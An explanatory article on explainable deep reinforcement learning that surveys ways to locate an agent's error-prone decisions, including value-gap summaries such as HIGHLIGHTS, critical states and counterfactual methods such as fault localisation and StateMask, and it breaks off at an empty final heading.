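# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents by locating their error-prone decisions

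## Reinforcement learning agents and what counts as a mistake

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of choices that earns as much reward as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the choices. Applications include video games, robotic manipulation and automated driving. The network's learned rule is stored in a large number of numerical weights, however, and neither users nor developers can tell from them why the agent made a particular choice. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such agents understandable. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023) links the need for explanations to human operators, who must judge when to trust an agent, when to take control from it and when to give it further advice.

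One way to help an operator is to point out the situations in which the agent is likely to choose wrongly. This requires a definition of a wrong choice and a way to recognise one when nobody knows the right answer. The definition is fairly easy, and researchers disagree mostly about how to recognise wrong choices.

### A small game

In the Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, a teaching game, a player crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The start is the bottom left corner, the goal is the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The player loses 1 point for each step, but a step into the cliff loses 100 points and puts the player back at the start.

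A state is a situation in which the agent has to choose an action. Here it is the player's position, and there are 37 possible states. The actions are up, right, down and left. The reward is the number that follows each action, −1 or −100. An episode is one run from start to goal. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Many tasks discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so a reward three steps away is multiplied by γ³. Without discounting, the best possible return in this game is −13, which takes one step up, eleven to the right and one down.

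The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. If the player makes the best moves afterwards, going right from the cell in the third row and sixth column, directly above the cliff, is worth −7, because the goal is seven steps away. Going up or left is worth −9. Going down is worth −113, which is 100 for the fall and 13 for the walk from the start.

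These values depend heavily on the policy that follows the move. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route along the cliff edge and makes no errors, except that in the seventh column it steps off the edge half the time. If this agent continues after the move, going right from the sixth column is worth −114, because both that step and every restart lead it into the seventh column. Going up is still worth −9, provided that the agent then stays in the second row until the last column. Judged by these values, the step right looks like a bad mistake, although the fault lies one cell further on. If we instead assume best play after the move, the step right is correct and the shortfall appears in the seventh column, where the agent errs.

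### Measuring a mistake

A mistake is an action whose true value, assuming best play afterwards, is lower than that of the best action available in the same state. The size of the mistake is the difference between the two values. In the sixth column, going up is a mistake of size 2 and going down is a mistake of size 106.

The shortfalls of an agent's decisions add up to its total loss. V(s) denotes the value of the best action in state s. In a game without chance or discounting, Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus V of the next state, so the shortfall of a decision is V(s), minus the reward, minus V of the next state. When these shortfalls are summed over an episode, every intermediate V cancels, leaving V of the starting state minus the return the agent collected. An agent that falls once from the sixth column and otherwise plays perfectly ends with −119, exactly 106 below the best possible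 −13. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove a general version for tasks of fixed length, which allows for chance and for any reference policy in place of the best one.

Counting mistakes without weighing their consequences can rank a worthless policy above a near-optimal one. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy departs from the reference policy on a vanishing share of its steps and earns no reward, while another departs on a constant share and earns within one point of the maximum.

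The definition also makes every mistake relative to the reward. A robot arm that wastes energy makes no mistake in this sense unless the reward penalizes energy use. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) accept this openly in *Learning from the Test*, their work on testing agents. They use the agent's training reward as the reference and leave the tester to add any other concerns to it.

### Why the true value is rarely available

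A computer can work out every value in Cliff Walking almost instantly. It can do the same for the Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, in which a cab picks up and drops off a passenger on a 5 by 5 grid, with six actions and 500 numbered states, of which 404 can occur. Most tasks that call for a neural network are far too large for this. According to He and colleagues, the optimal solution is either unknown or intractable in the environments where people use deep reinforcement learning. Software testers call this the oracle problem, meaning that they must check an output without having the correct one. Experts could judge decisions by hand, but not as many as are needed.

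Some board games are a partial exception. Chess has tablebases, which store the result of perfect play from every position with up to a certain small number of pieces. With more pieces on the board, chess engines find strong moves but usually cannot guarantee that they are correct, as *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes. Connect Four has an exact solver for the whole game. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) used it to grade an agent trained for the study with the method of AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Over 60 games, the agent chose a move that the solver rated best 78.5% of the time, and every game contained at least one mismatch. On 56 positions reached by random moves, the rate fell to 59%. The solver also scores fast wins above slow ones, so some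 of these mismatches did not affect whether the agent won or lost, and whether they count as mistakes depends again on the reward. Still, the agent played strongly even though a sizeable share of its moves fell short of the best, and it would be hard to identify those moves without a solver.

Where no solver exists, researchers need another way to identify mistakes, and the obvious candidate is the agent's own value estimates. A deep Q-network, or DQN, outputs an estimate of Q(s,a) for every action. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, it never makes a mistake by this standard. The estimates also tend to be too high, because training moves each one towards the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. Double DQN, a common remedy, separates choosing the action from rating it, but *Deep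 Double Q-learning* (2025) describes it as only a partial cure. An equal error everywhere might do no harm, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) points out that in practice the error differs between states and between actions, which distorts comparisons between them.

He and colleagues use a rival agent as another stand-in. They train this challenger on records of the original agent's behaviour, start both from the same state, and report a flaw wherever the challenger earns more. Across five simulated control tasks, they found an average of 2,518 flaws per task, counting any difference in reward, however small. When the challenger earns more, it has demonstrated a better course of action, which is solid evidence that the original agent went wrong somewhere in the episode but doesn't show at which decision. When the challenger fails to earn more, this is much weaker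 evidence that the original agent is close to optimal than He and colleagues suggest, because a challenger that learned only from the agent's own records may share its blind spots.

### What an explainer has access to

How useful these stand-ins are depends on how much access researchers have to the agent. The minimum is a record of its states and actions. *BET* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses only this record and treats the network and its value estimates as inaccessible. Such a record shows what the agent did in similar situations, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

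Querying the policy also lets a researcher present any state, including one the agent never visited, and read off the action. Testing whether a slight change to a state flips the decision requires this access. It also helps with copying an agent. VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, trains a decision tree to imitate a network, has the tree play, and queries the network for the action it would have taken in the states the tree reaches. A record of the network's own games might not contain those states. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) instead offers a way to copy an agent from a fixed set of recorded episodes, without continued queries to the original.

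A simulator lets the explainer put the environment into a chosen state, force a different action and watch the result. Averaging the results of many such runs gives an estimate of the action value, but the agent itself usually chooses the later actions, so the estimate has the cliff-edge problem described above. With access to the network, the explainer can use its value estimates, its probabilities for each action and its gradients, which measure how strongly each input affects the output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) separates model-specific methods, which rely on a particular type of policy, from model-agnostic ones, which treat the agent as a black box.

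### Critical, unstable and error-prone

Three properties are easy to confuse. A state is critical if the choice of action there greatly affects the return, whether or not the agent chooses well. A decision is unstable if a small change in the state would change the decision. A state is error-prone if the agent is likely to make a mistake there.

The table shows four invented cases, each with two possible actions. Each row represents a cluster of nearly identical situations, so an agent with a fixed rule can still act differently from one visit to the next. The value gap is the difference in value between the better and worse actions, and the expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by that gap.

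| State | Value gap | How often the agent is wrong | Share of the rarer action | Expected loss per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | never | 0% | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.05 |
| C | 10 | always | 0% | 10 |
| D | 10 | 30% | 30% | 3 |

Ranking states by value gap ties A, C and D for first place, although the agent always chooses correctly in A and always chooses wrongly in C. Ranking by inconsistency, the share of the rarer action, puts B first and D second, although the choice in B hardly matters. It also gives C, the worst state of the four, the same score as A. Multiplying the gap by the inconsistency handles D better but still gives C a score of zero. The agent's choices alone can't distinguish A from C, because in both states it takes the same action every time and the stakes are high. Telling them apart requires some information about which action is better.

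There is some reason to hope that states like A and B are more common than states like C, though this is an empirical question. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) uses the term action gap for the difference in value between the best action and the second best. According to *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014), a wrong choice loses a lot of value where the gap is large, but it is also less likely, because an estimate has to be far off to put the wrong action first. Where the gap is small, a wrong choice is more likely but loses little. This argument assumes moderate errors, and a network's estimates can be much further off in parts of the task where it has little experience. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) allows for a case close to C, in which a state that the user considers critical is missing from the set of critical states computed from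 the policy. It advises the user to take control immediately.

An unstable decision also may or may not be a mistake. *Impartial Games*, a 2022 paper on reinforcement learning in games such as Nim, cites a finding that small changes to a position can lead the Go program KataGo to choose a worse move, even when the best move stays the same. In that case, the unstable decision is a mistake. In Cliff Walking, however, a player in the second row and sixth column can reach the goal in eight steps by going either right or down first, so an agent that switches between those moves is inconsistent but loses nothing.

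The last column of the table shows the loss per visit, so the total loss also depends on how often the agent visits each state. If it passes through D in every episode and through C in one of a hundred, it loses an average of 3 points per episode at D and 0.1 at C.

### Where to look

Explanations of these agents differ in what they show the user. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an observation that influence a decision, for instance by blurring a patch of the screen and measuring how much the policy changes. The 2018 paper *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* reports that such maps helped non-experts reason about game-playing agents. But Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, consider them insufficient because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective. Other methods train a surrogate model, a simpler copy of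 the policy that a person can read, most often a decision tree. Milani and colleagues object that this explains the copy rather than the original. A smaller group of methods picks out moments in an episode that deserve attention. Among more than 250 papers, Saulières lists eight that summarise a policy by its critical states and four that look for the important elements of a given sequence.

Researchers have tried four ways to find where an agent is likely to err. The first is to look for states where the choice of action matters most according to the agent's own value estimates. The second is to look for states where a different action would change the result. StateMask does this by training a second network to determine when a random action may replace the agent's own. The third is to look for states where the agent's decisions are inconsistent, which BET does by measuring how far a state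 lies from clusters of states in which the agent took the same action. The fourth is to start from a safety requirement, such as staying off a cliff, and estimate in which states the agent risks breaking it.

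## First view: look where the agent's own values say the choice matters

Many decisions make little difference. A car alone on a motorway can speed up a little or drift slightly to one side without affecting the journey, but when the car in front brakes hard, very few responses will avoid a crash. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Sandy Huang, Kush Bhatia, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan conclude that a user only needs to know what a policy does in the few states where the choice matters. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) make a similar case and compare their summaries to the videos that sports scouts prepare of a player's games. Watching whole runs takes a long time, and a viewer who stops early may miss the important part.

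Someone still has to find those moments. Both groups use the agent's own action values to do it.

### Scores built from action values

Amir and Amir define the importance of a state as the best action value minus the worst, so I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a). Huang and colleagues subtract the average over all actions instead, and call a state critical if max Q(s,a) − mean Q(s,a) exceeds a chosen threshold. This difference is the expected loss in value from making this one choice at random.

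Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, derive almost the same formula as Huang's. They give the agent an extra "lazy" action, which hands the decision to a default policy, and impose a penalty η whenever the agent decides for itself. The lazy gap is max Q(s,a) minus the average Q(s,a), with each action weighted by how often the default policy picks it. An optimal agent takes control only where the gap exceeds η. If the default policy picks uniformly at random, the formula is the same as Huang's, although the values include the penalties the agent will incur later.

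Suppose an agent driving a car comes up behind a slow lorry, and it values braking at 10, changing lane at 8 and accelerating at 0. The table compares this state with one in which changing lane is also worth 0.

| Score | Values 10, 8, 0 | Values 10, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 10 | 10 |
| Best minus average (the lazy gap with a random default) | 4 | 6.7 |
| Lazy gap if the default policy always changes lane | 2 | 10 |
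| Best minus second best | 2 | 10 |

Best minus worst is the same in both states, although the first has two good options and the second only one. The lazy gap depends on the default policy. With η = 3, the agent would decide for itself in the first state if the default were random, but not if the default always changed lane.

The last row is the action gap, which Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) adopted in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* when they applied HIGHLIGHTS to deep Q-networks. The best-minus-worst score had worked in a Pacman game with four moves but did badly in an Atari version with nine joystick actions. They suspect the cause is overlap between actions such as "left" and "top left", which may lead the agent to ignore some of them completely. Overlap is also a problem for the action gap, which is close to zero when "left" and "top left" are equally good, even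 if every other action is fatal.

Huang and colleagues also offer a criterion that uses the entropy of the policy's action probabilities instead of action values. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a state and highest if all actions are equally likely. A state is critical if its entropy is low. Under a deterministic policy, every state would be critical, so they train their agents with soft actor-critic, a method that encourages random behaviour where it loses little reward. Even then, they found the value-based criterion more reliable.

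### From scores to a summary

HIGHLIGHTS turns the scores into a short video. With the settings that Amir and Amir used, it works as follows:

1. The agent plays 50 simulated games, and the algorithm scores each state as it comes up.
2. The algorithm keeps a list of five states. Once the list is full, a new state gets in only if it scores higher than the lowest on the list, which it replaces.
3. For each state on the list, the algorithm saves a clip of 40 steps, ten of them after the important state, so that the viewer sees what led up to the decision and what followed.
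4. After adding a state, the algorithm passes over the next 50 states to keep the clips from overlapping.

If the highest-scoring moments resemble each other, all five clips may show nearly the same situation. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar one on the list and replaces that one if the new state scores higher. The list can then include situations that are less important but different.

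Huang and colleagues use clustering to vary the states they show the user. They record 10,000 steps of driving, keep the most critical 10%, and sort these into ten clusters by activity in the policy network's last hidden layer. The user then sees what the policy does in the most critical state of each cluster.

### What viewers learned

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three Pacman agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, chose which one should play on their behalf, and earned a 10-cent bonus for picking the better agent. In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The first five clips helped least in what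 should have been the easiest comparison, between the weakest agent and the strongest, apparently because the strongest took more risks early on.

A second experiment, with 48 participants, compared the two versions of the algorithm. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, and made no significant difference in the others. In both experiments, participants' confidence predicted their accuracy poorly. These agents computed their values from seven hand-made features, but the approach also worked with neural networks. Huber and colleagues report that people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries were better at comparing agents and describing their strategies than people who saw typical moments of play. Adding saliency maps mostly made no significant difference. HIGHLIGHTS is still used as a baseline, for instance in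 the user study of *From Actions to Words* (2025), which describes policies in text.

Huang and colleagues studied when people would take control from a policy. In their driving study, 60 participants saw two policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The two crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 steps, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. One group saw each policy's critical states, another saw a minute of driving, and a third saw randomly chosen states. Only the group that saw critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. This group also tended to rate the better policy higher, but that difference was not statistically significant.

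### Moments that a value gap misses

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the value gap is too narrow a criterion. They also look for states that the agent visits very often or very rarely, and for states where it nearly always picks the same action or spreads its choices widely. They identify local minima, whose value is no higher than that of any state the agent can reach next, and local maxima, whose value is no lower. They then extract the most likely sequence from a minimum to a maximum, which shows how the agent recovers from a bad situation.

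Sequeira and Gervasio tested these elements on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on floating logs. One agent was well tuned and reached level 4.6 on average. A second could see cars from too far away and became overcautious, reaching level 2.0. For the third, they raised the penalty for dying in the river from 200 to 10,000 points, and it never entered the river or finished the first level. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each of the 77 watched six of eleven kinds of summary and judged where the agents spent their time, where they needed practice and how capable they were.

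No kind of summary worked for every agent. Clips of minima alone made the best agent look worse than it was, and clips of favourable moments alone were also misleading. Summaries that mixed frequent and rare situations did well on the question about practice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the participants' answers and the places where the agents lost lives was 0.01 for the best agent and 0.04 for the overcautious one. A summary with one clip of every kind did poorly, perhaps because it confused people.

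All eleven summaries failed for the agent that avoided the river. Its distance on the same question was never below 0.44, and viewers thought it needed practice everywhere. Part of the problem is that the measure counts deaths. This agent was often killed by a car after turning back from the river, so it died on land even though its mistake was refusing to jump onto a log. It had learned from a distorted penalty that jumping was by far the worst option, so its own values would make that refusal look like the right choice in a critical state.

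### When the values are wrong

A high score should at least mean that the choice matters. Jacq and colleagues compared three scores in a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The best-minus-worst score mainly reflected how close the agent was to the treasure, and the action gap was the same everywhere on the optimal path. Only the lazy gap highlighted the key, the doors and the treasure.

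In the Atari game Gravitar, an agent came close to the score of a standard DQN while choosing fewer than 10% of its own actions and leaving the rest to a random default policy. In Zaxxon, such an agent reached 80% of the DQN's score while choosing less than 30% of its actions. This is good evidence that most decisions in these games matter little. However, training with the penalty produces a new agent, and the states in which it takes control may not be the ones that matter most for the agent a user wants to understand.

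A more serious problem is that any errors in the agent's values carry over into the scores. In the lorry example, the agent values braking at 10, changing lane at 8 and accelerating at 0. If braking is really worth only 3 because another car is following too closely, the state still scores 10 by best minus worst, and the summary shows the agent braking when it should have changed lane. If the agent has instead not learned that lorries are dangerous, it might value braking at 8.0, changing lane at 8.1 and accelerating at 8.2, when accelerating is really worth −50. It then accelerates, but the state scores only 0.2 and is left out of the summary, even though this may be the worst decision of the drive.

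Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to recognise the states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the values of several agents. A well-trained agent can have the same problem in unfamiliar situations. Best minus worst is especially prone to error because it depends on the estimated value of an action that a competent agent rarely takes, and so has had little chance to correct. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, goes further and argues that value networks are unsuitable for questions about what would have happened otherwise, because they were not designed for that purpose. Lee altered situations in the Atari game Amidar and found that a DQN failed to generalise to them. Lee proposes instead comparing the reward the agent earns by continuing from a state with the reward a baseline policy would earn from there.

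### Who judges the selected moments

Even with perfect values, a large gap doesn't mean the agent chose badly, as with states A and C in the earlier four-state table. The usual reply is that the score only has to select the moments, and a person watching them can judge the agent's choices. Amir and Amir want their summaries to show failures as well as successes, and Huang and colleagues explicitly assume the user is an expert at the task.

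This reply works for the car that brakes when it should change lane, because the viewer sees the wrong action. It is much weaker for the car that accelerates, because the viewer has to notice that a situation is missing. Huang and colleagues tested both cases with 72 participants and the video game Pong, using sets of critical states they had assembled by hand. When a set included a wrong action, participants trusted the policy significantly less and were less willing to deploy it. Their ratings did not fall when a set left out an important situation, and although they took control somewhat more often, the evidence for this was weak. Nearly half also took control in critical situations that they had seen the policy handle correctly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method places a heavy burden on the user.

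Most of the encouraging results above also come from an easier task, choosing the better of two agents. That requires only a general impression, whereas finding a mistake requires judging a particular decision. Even the general impression can be wrong. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may act alike in their most important states, so their summaries look the same. It proposes showing the states where the agents disagree.

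A simulator can help judge whether a choice matters. *Know your Trajectory* (F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) scores whole runs instead of single states. In each state, the method multiplies the difference between the best and worst action values by a measure of closeness to the goal, |V(s)/V(final state)|, then averages the result over the run. It then revisits each state in the top-ranked run, forbids the original action there, and lets the agent continue.

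The test used runs from all stages of training. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five runs ranked highest by the gap between best and worst action values alone all hit the limit of 1,000 steps and earned 117 points on average. The top five by the new score took 319 steps and earned 207 points. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, the improvement was slight, from 70.0 steps to 68.8. The agent loses a point with each step in Acrobot, so V(s) should shrink towards zero as the agent nears the goal, and the supposed measure of closeness would then be largest far from the goal.

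The forced alternatives are more useful than the ranking for finding mistakes. In both games, some alternatives did better than the run ranked highest by best minus worst, so a run full of large value gaps can still contain poor choices. The alternatives to the run ranked highest by the new score did worse, taking longer in Acrobot and earning less in LunarLander. The ranking is less informative for a fully trained agent, because nearly all its runs are equally good. For such agents, F and colleagues suggest finding the few critical states within a single run and trying other actions only there.

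## Second view: look where a different action changes the result

An agent's value estimates can be badly wrong, for example when a driving agent has not learned that lorries are dangerous. A second group of methods ignores these estimates and checks whether a different action would have changed the result. In *Causal policy ranking*, McNamee and Chockler (2021) trace the idea to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. On this account, a decision causes a success if it came first and the success would not have happened without it.

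*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with Pong. While the ball flies towards the opponent, the agent can move its paddle at random for a few steps and still get back in time, so those steps are not critical. The moment just before the ball reaches the agent's paddle is critical, because a random move then will probably lose the point.

The obvious way to find such moments is to replay the game with a different action and compare the results, which requires a simulator. Without one, a researcher can still try to learn from recordings which steps correlate with a good or bad result.

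### Learning from recordings

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) needs only the states, actions and rewards of recorded episodes. It trains a model to predict the final reward of an episode from its steps and uses the model's weights to rank the steps. The final reward is the outcome in games such as Pong and the total reward in games that give a reward at every step.

Many kinds of network can make this prediction, but it is harder to get a trustworthy ranking out of them. Attention networks, for instance, give each step a weight at the input, and a second network then processes the weighted steps. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that the weights don't faithfully reflect what the second network learns. They therefore put their weights at the very end of the model, which has three parts:

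1. A recurrent network reads the episode in order, carrying information forward from earlier steps. It turns each state and action into a list of numbers, and a small extra network turns the last of these lists into a summary of the whole episode.
2. A Gaussian process converts this information into a single number for each step, f₁ to f_T. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that expects similar inputs to have similar outputs.
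3. A linear predictor multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds them up, so the predicted reward is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_Tf_T. The steps with the largest weights count as the most important.

The Gaussian process measures similarity with a function called a kernel. EDGE uses k(x,x′) = exp(−½(x − x′)ᵀΘ(x − x′)), with a learned scaling Θ. The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. One such kernel compares individual steps and another compares episode summaries, and the model adds the two with learned weights. Two steps can therefore count as similar if their situations are alike or if they belong to similar episodes. Guo and colleagues attribute much of EDGE's advantage over other sequence models to the second kind of similarity, which those models ignore. An exact calculation would be too slow because its running time grows with the cube of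 the amount of data, so they summarise the data with a smaller set of learned reference points.

In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so if step 40 has a large weight, it counts as important in all of them. That is reasonable when episodes unfold similarly, but in a long game step 40 may be a decisive return in one episode and idle waiting in another. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues look for other steps that correlate strongly with the ones that matter overall. They also describe a variant in which a small network computes new weights for each episode.

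A more basic limitation is that EDGE never changes an action. Its weights show which steps help to predict the result, and a step can do that even if the agent's action there has no effect on the result. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. Once the ball is out of reach, the state predicts the loss perfectly, but no action can prevent it, and the decision that put the paddle in the wrong place came earlier.

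### Swapping in a default action

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Sun and colleagues, 2020) changes the agent's actions, using a software testing technique called spectrum-based fault localisation. Programmers run a set of tests, record which lines of code each test executes, and rank the lines by how strongly they are associated with failure. A line that runs in most failing tests and few passing ones is the first place to look for the bug.

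For an agent, states take the place of lines of code. "Executing" a state means using the agent's own action there, and "not executing" it means using a default action, such as repeating the previous one. The method works as follows:

1. The user defines success, for instance a return of at least 0.8 in a grid world.
2. The agent plays a large number of altered runs, 5,000 in the grid world. When a run first reaches a state, the algorithm replaces the agent's action with the default with a fixed probability, and it sticks to that choice if the run returns to the state.
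3. For each state, the algorithm counts how many runs passed and failed with the agent's own action, and how many passed and failed with the default. It leaves out runs that never reached the state.
4. A formula turns the four counts into a score.

The table shows three invented states. Each has 100 runs, 60 with the agent's own action and 40 with the default. The scores come from the Ochiai formula, one of four that Pouget and colleagues use.

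| State | Own action: passed / failed | Default: passed / failed | Ochiai score for failure | Ochiai score for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 45 / 15 | 5 / 35 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Corridor | 30 / 30 | 20 / 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Dead end | 15 / 45 | 35 / 5 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

In software testing, a line of code's Ochiai score is the number of failed runs that executed it, divided by the square root of the product of the total number of failed runs and the total number of runs that executed it. The doorway scores 15/√(50 × 60), or 0.27. The dead end scores 45/√(50 × 60), or 0.82, because the agent's own action there usually ends in failure while the default usually succeeds.

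Pouget and colleagues print the formula in this form, but they want to rank the decisions that secure success, and their results fit that aim. In the grid world, places where the agent has to turn score higher than straight stretches. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, states score higher when the pole is close to falling. Getting this ranking requires counting passes where the software tester counts failures, as in the last column, or making an equivalent change. The original version, which ranks the dead end first, is better for finding mistakes.

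The method is hard to apply to large state spaces because it can only score states that appear in the altered runs. Pouget and colleagues therefore merge similar states. For Atari games they shrink the screen to 18 by 14 grey pixels, and in Breakout they also tried using only the positions of the ball and the paddle.

To check the ranking, they kept the agent's own actions in the top-ranked states and used the default, repeating the last action, everywhere else. In CartPole, the simplified agent recovered 90% of the original reward with only 22% of its actions coming from the original agent, compared with 69% under a random ranking. In Space Invaders, it needed 93% to recover the same share of the reward. These figures use whichever of the four formulas did best. With this default, most of the agent's decisions were dispensable in CartPole but not in Space Invaders.

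A small experiment in the same work is more relevant to finding mistakes. Pouget and colleagues ranked CartPole states by their importance to a good policy, which earned the maximum of 200 points. They then compared its actions with those of a policy that had stopped training early and earned 97. The two policies agreed on 80% of actions in the top tenth of states, but on only about 64% overall. Pouget and colleagues suggest that an agent learns what to do in the most important states first. If so, someone who inspected only those states would miss most of what was wrong with the weaker policy. But this is one simple task, and a disagreement between two policies isn't always a mistake.

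Success and failure are a coarse measure of the result. McNamee and Chockler use the expected return instead and define the causal effect of an action as

C(s,a) = V(own action) − average V(random action).

Both terms are the expected return from the start of the episode if the agent follows its policy everywhere except at this one step. The formula resembles the criticality score of Huang and colleagues, which also subtracts an average over actions. Their score can't be negative because it starts from the action the agent values most highly. McNamee and Chockler start from the action the agent takes and estimate both terms from sampled runs, so their score is negative if a random action would do better. In 20 grid worlds with lava, McNamee and Chockler's ranking worked about as well as fault localisation for simplifying policies.

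Changing one decision at a time can also miss decisions that matter together. Suppose a car has two chances to move over before its motorway exit, and the agent takes the first. If an experimenter replaces that action, the agent uses its second chance and still makes the exit. Replacing only the later action changes nothing either, because the car has already moved over. Each decision therefore has an effect of zero, but replacing both makes the car miss the exit.

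Levin and Chockler (2023), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, argue that a single state can't be especially important by itself, particularly in complex environments, so they rank groups of states instead. In one set of tests, the default replaces most of the agent's actions, and they record where the agent kept its own action in successful runs. In a second set, the default replaces only a few actions, and they record where it did so in failed runs. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then picks out states that recur together in these records. In the Atari games Bowling and Krull, the groups recovered most of the reward with fewer of the agent's states than fault localisation needed. In many other games, the method beat only one of the two main alternatives, and Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods.

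### Training a mask

StateMask changes many decisions at once and learns which ones it can change without affecting the return. Cheng and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on EDGE, developed it because they were dissatisfied with EDGE. They argue that EDGE's statistical model copes poorly with long episodes and that errors in predicting the final reward carry over into the ranking. One reason is probably that each episode supplies a single final reward, while the linear predictor needs a weight for every step. With episodes of 1,000 steps, EDGE has to learn 1,000 weights in addition to the earlier parts of the model. In their own tests, StateMask's advantage over EDGE was particularly clear in two complex games, StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu. They also object that EDGE has to build a separate model for each new episode. This seems to conflict with the original description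 of EDGE, in which one model covers a whole set of episodes.

StateMask needs a simulator and query access to the agent, but it doesn't use the agent's value estimates or the internals of its network. A second network, the mask network, takes in the state and outputs the probability of replacing the agent's action with a random one. A lower probability means the state is more important.

The aim is to minimise |η(π) − η(π̄)|, where π̄ is the original agent, π is the same agent with the mask applied, and η is the expected discounted return. Never replacing an action would solve this trivially, so Cheng and colleagues add a sparsity constraint that requires the mask to replace at least a fraction c of the agent's actions on average. If c is 0.4, the mask must select the 40% of actions whose replacement changes the expected return least.

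During training, a bonus for masking, with weight w, replaces the constraint. Cheng and colleagues set w to zero in five of their ten games, including CartPole and StarCraft II, so the training objective in those games doesn't reward masking itself. If the action makes no difference in some state, the mask network gets little training signal to change its initial probability, so its scores there may be partly arbitrary.

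The absolute value causes another difficulty. One could raise the masked agent's return whenever it is too low and reduce it whenever it is too high, but training might then swing back and forth without settling. Cheng and colleagues instead try to keep each new return between the previous one and its mirror image on the other side of the target:

η(old) ≤ η(new) ≤ 2η(π̄) − η(old).

If the original agent earns 10 and the masked agent currently earns 6, the next version of the masked agent has to earn between 6 and 14, so the gap can never grow beyond 4. But if the masked agent already earns 12, its next return would have to be at least 12 and at most 8, which is impossible. The proof therefore doesn't cover a masked agent that outperforms the original.

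The training loop is as follows:

1. Run the original agent 500 times to estimate η(π̄).
2. Let the masked agent play. At each step the mask network draws a 0 or a 1. With a 0 the agent's own action goes ahead, and with a 1 a different, random action takes its place.
3. Estimate the advantage of each of these draws, meaning how much better it turned out than expected in that state.
4. Update the mask network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method that limits how far a network can change in one update. Draws with a positive advantage become more likely, and the bonus w favours masking.
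5. Adjust a multiplier λ, which starts at zero and rises when the masked agent's return exceeds the upper limit. Once λ is greater than 1, step 4 works in reverse and pushes the return down.
6. Repeat from step 2.

The original agent stays the same throughout. Across the ten games, the masked agent's return differed from the original's by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most. In a game of Connect 4 that the agent won, StateMask highlighted its first move and its last two. These highlights make sense because an opening in the centre column usually gives an advantage, and the agent's second-to-last move left the opponent unable to avoid defeat.

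In games with several agents, StateMask trains a separate mask for each agent and treats the others as part of the environment. This may make the effect of an action hard to interpret. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) points out that an action in such settings typically affects the outcome indirectly. A large change in the return may come from how a teammate reacts.

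In *MAGIC-MASK*, Maliha and Hougen (2025) try to adapt the method to groups of agents. Each agent has a mask network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, the agent follows its policy, and otherwise it acts at random. After each round, the agents share the states in which they acted at random so their partners can explore elsewhere. The stated objective is again to keep the return close to the original.

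In practice, the mask networks train on a substitute loss that measures how far the average output is from 0.5. A network that outputs 0.5 everywhere minimises this loss without distinguishing between states, so any information about which states matter has to come from the additional terms for preserving the return and staying close to the original behaviour. Maliha and Hougen also train the agents and their masks together, starting from random policies, so MAGIC-MASK is better suited to building new agents than to explaining existing ones.

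### Choosing how large a disturbance to test

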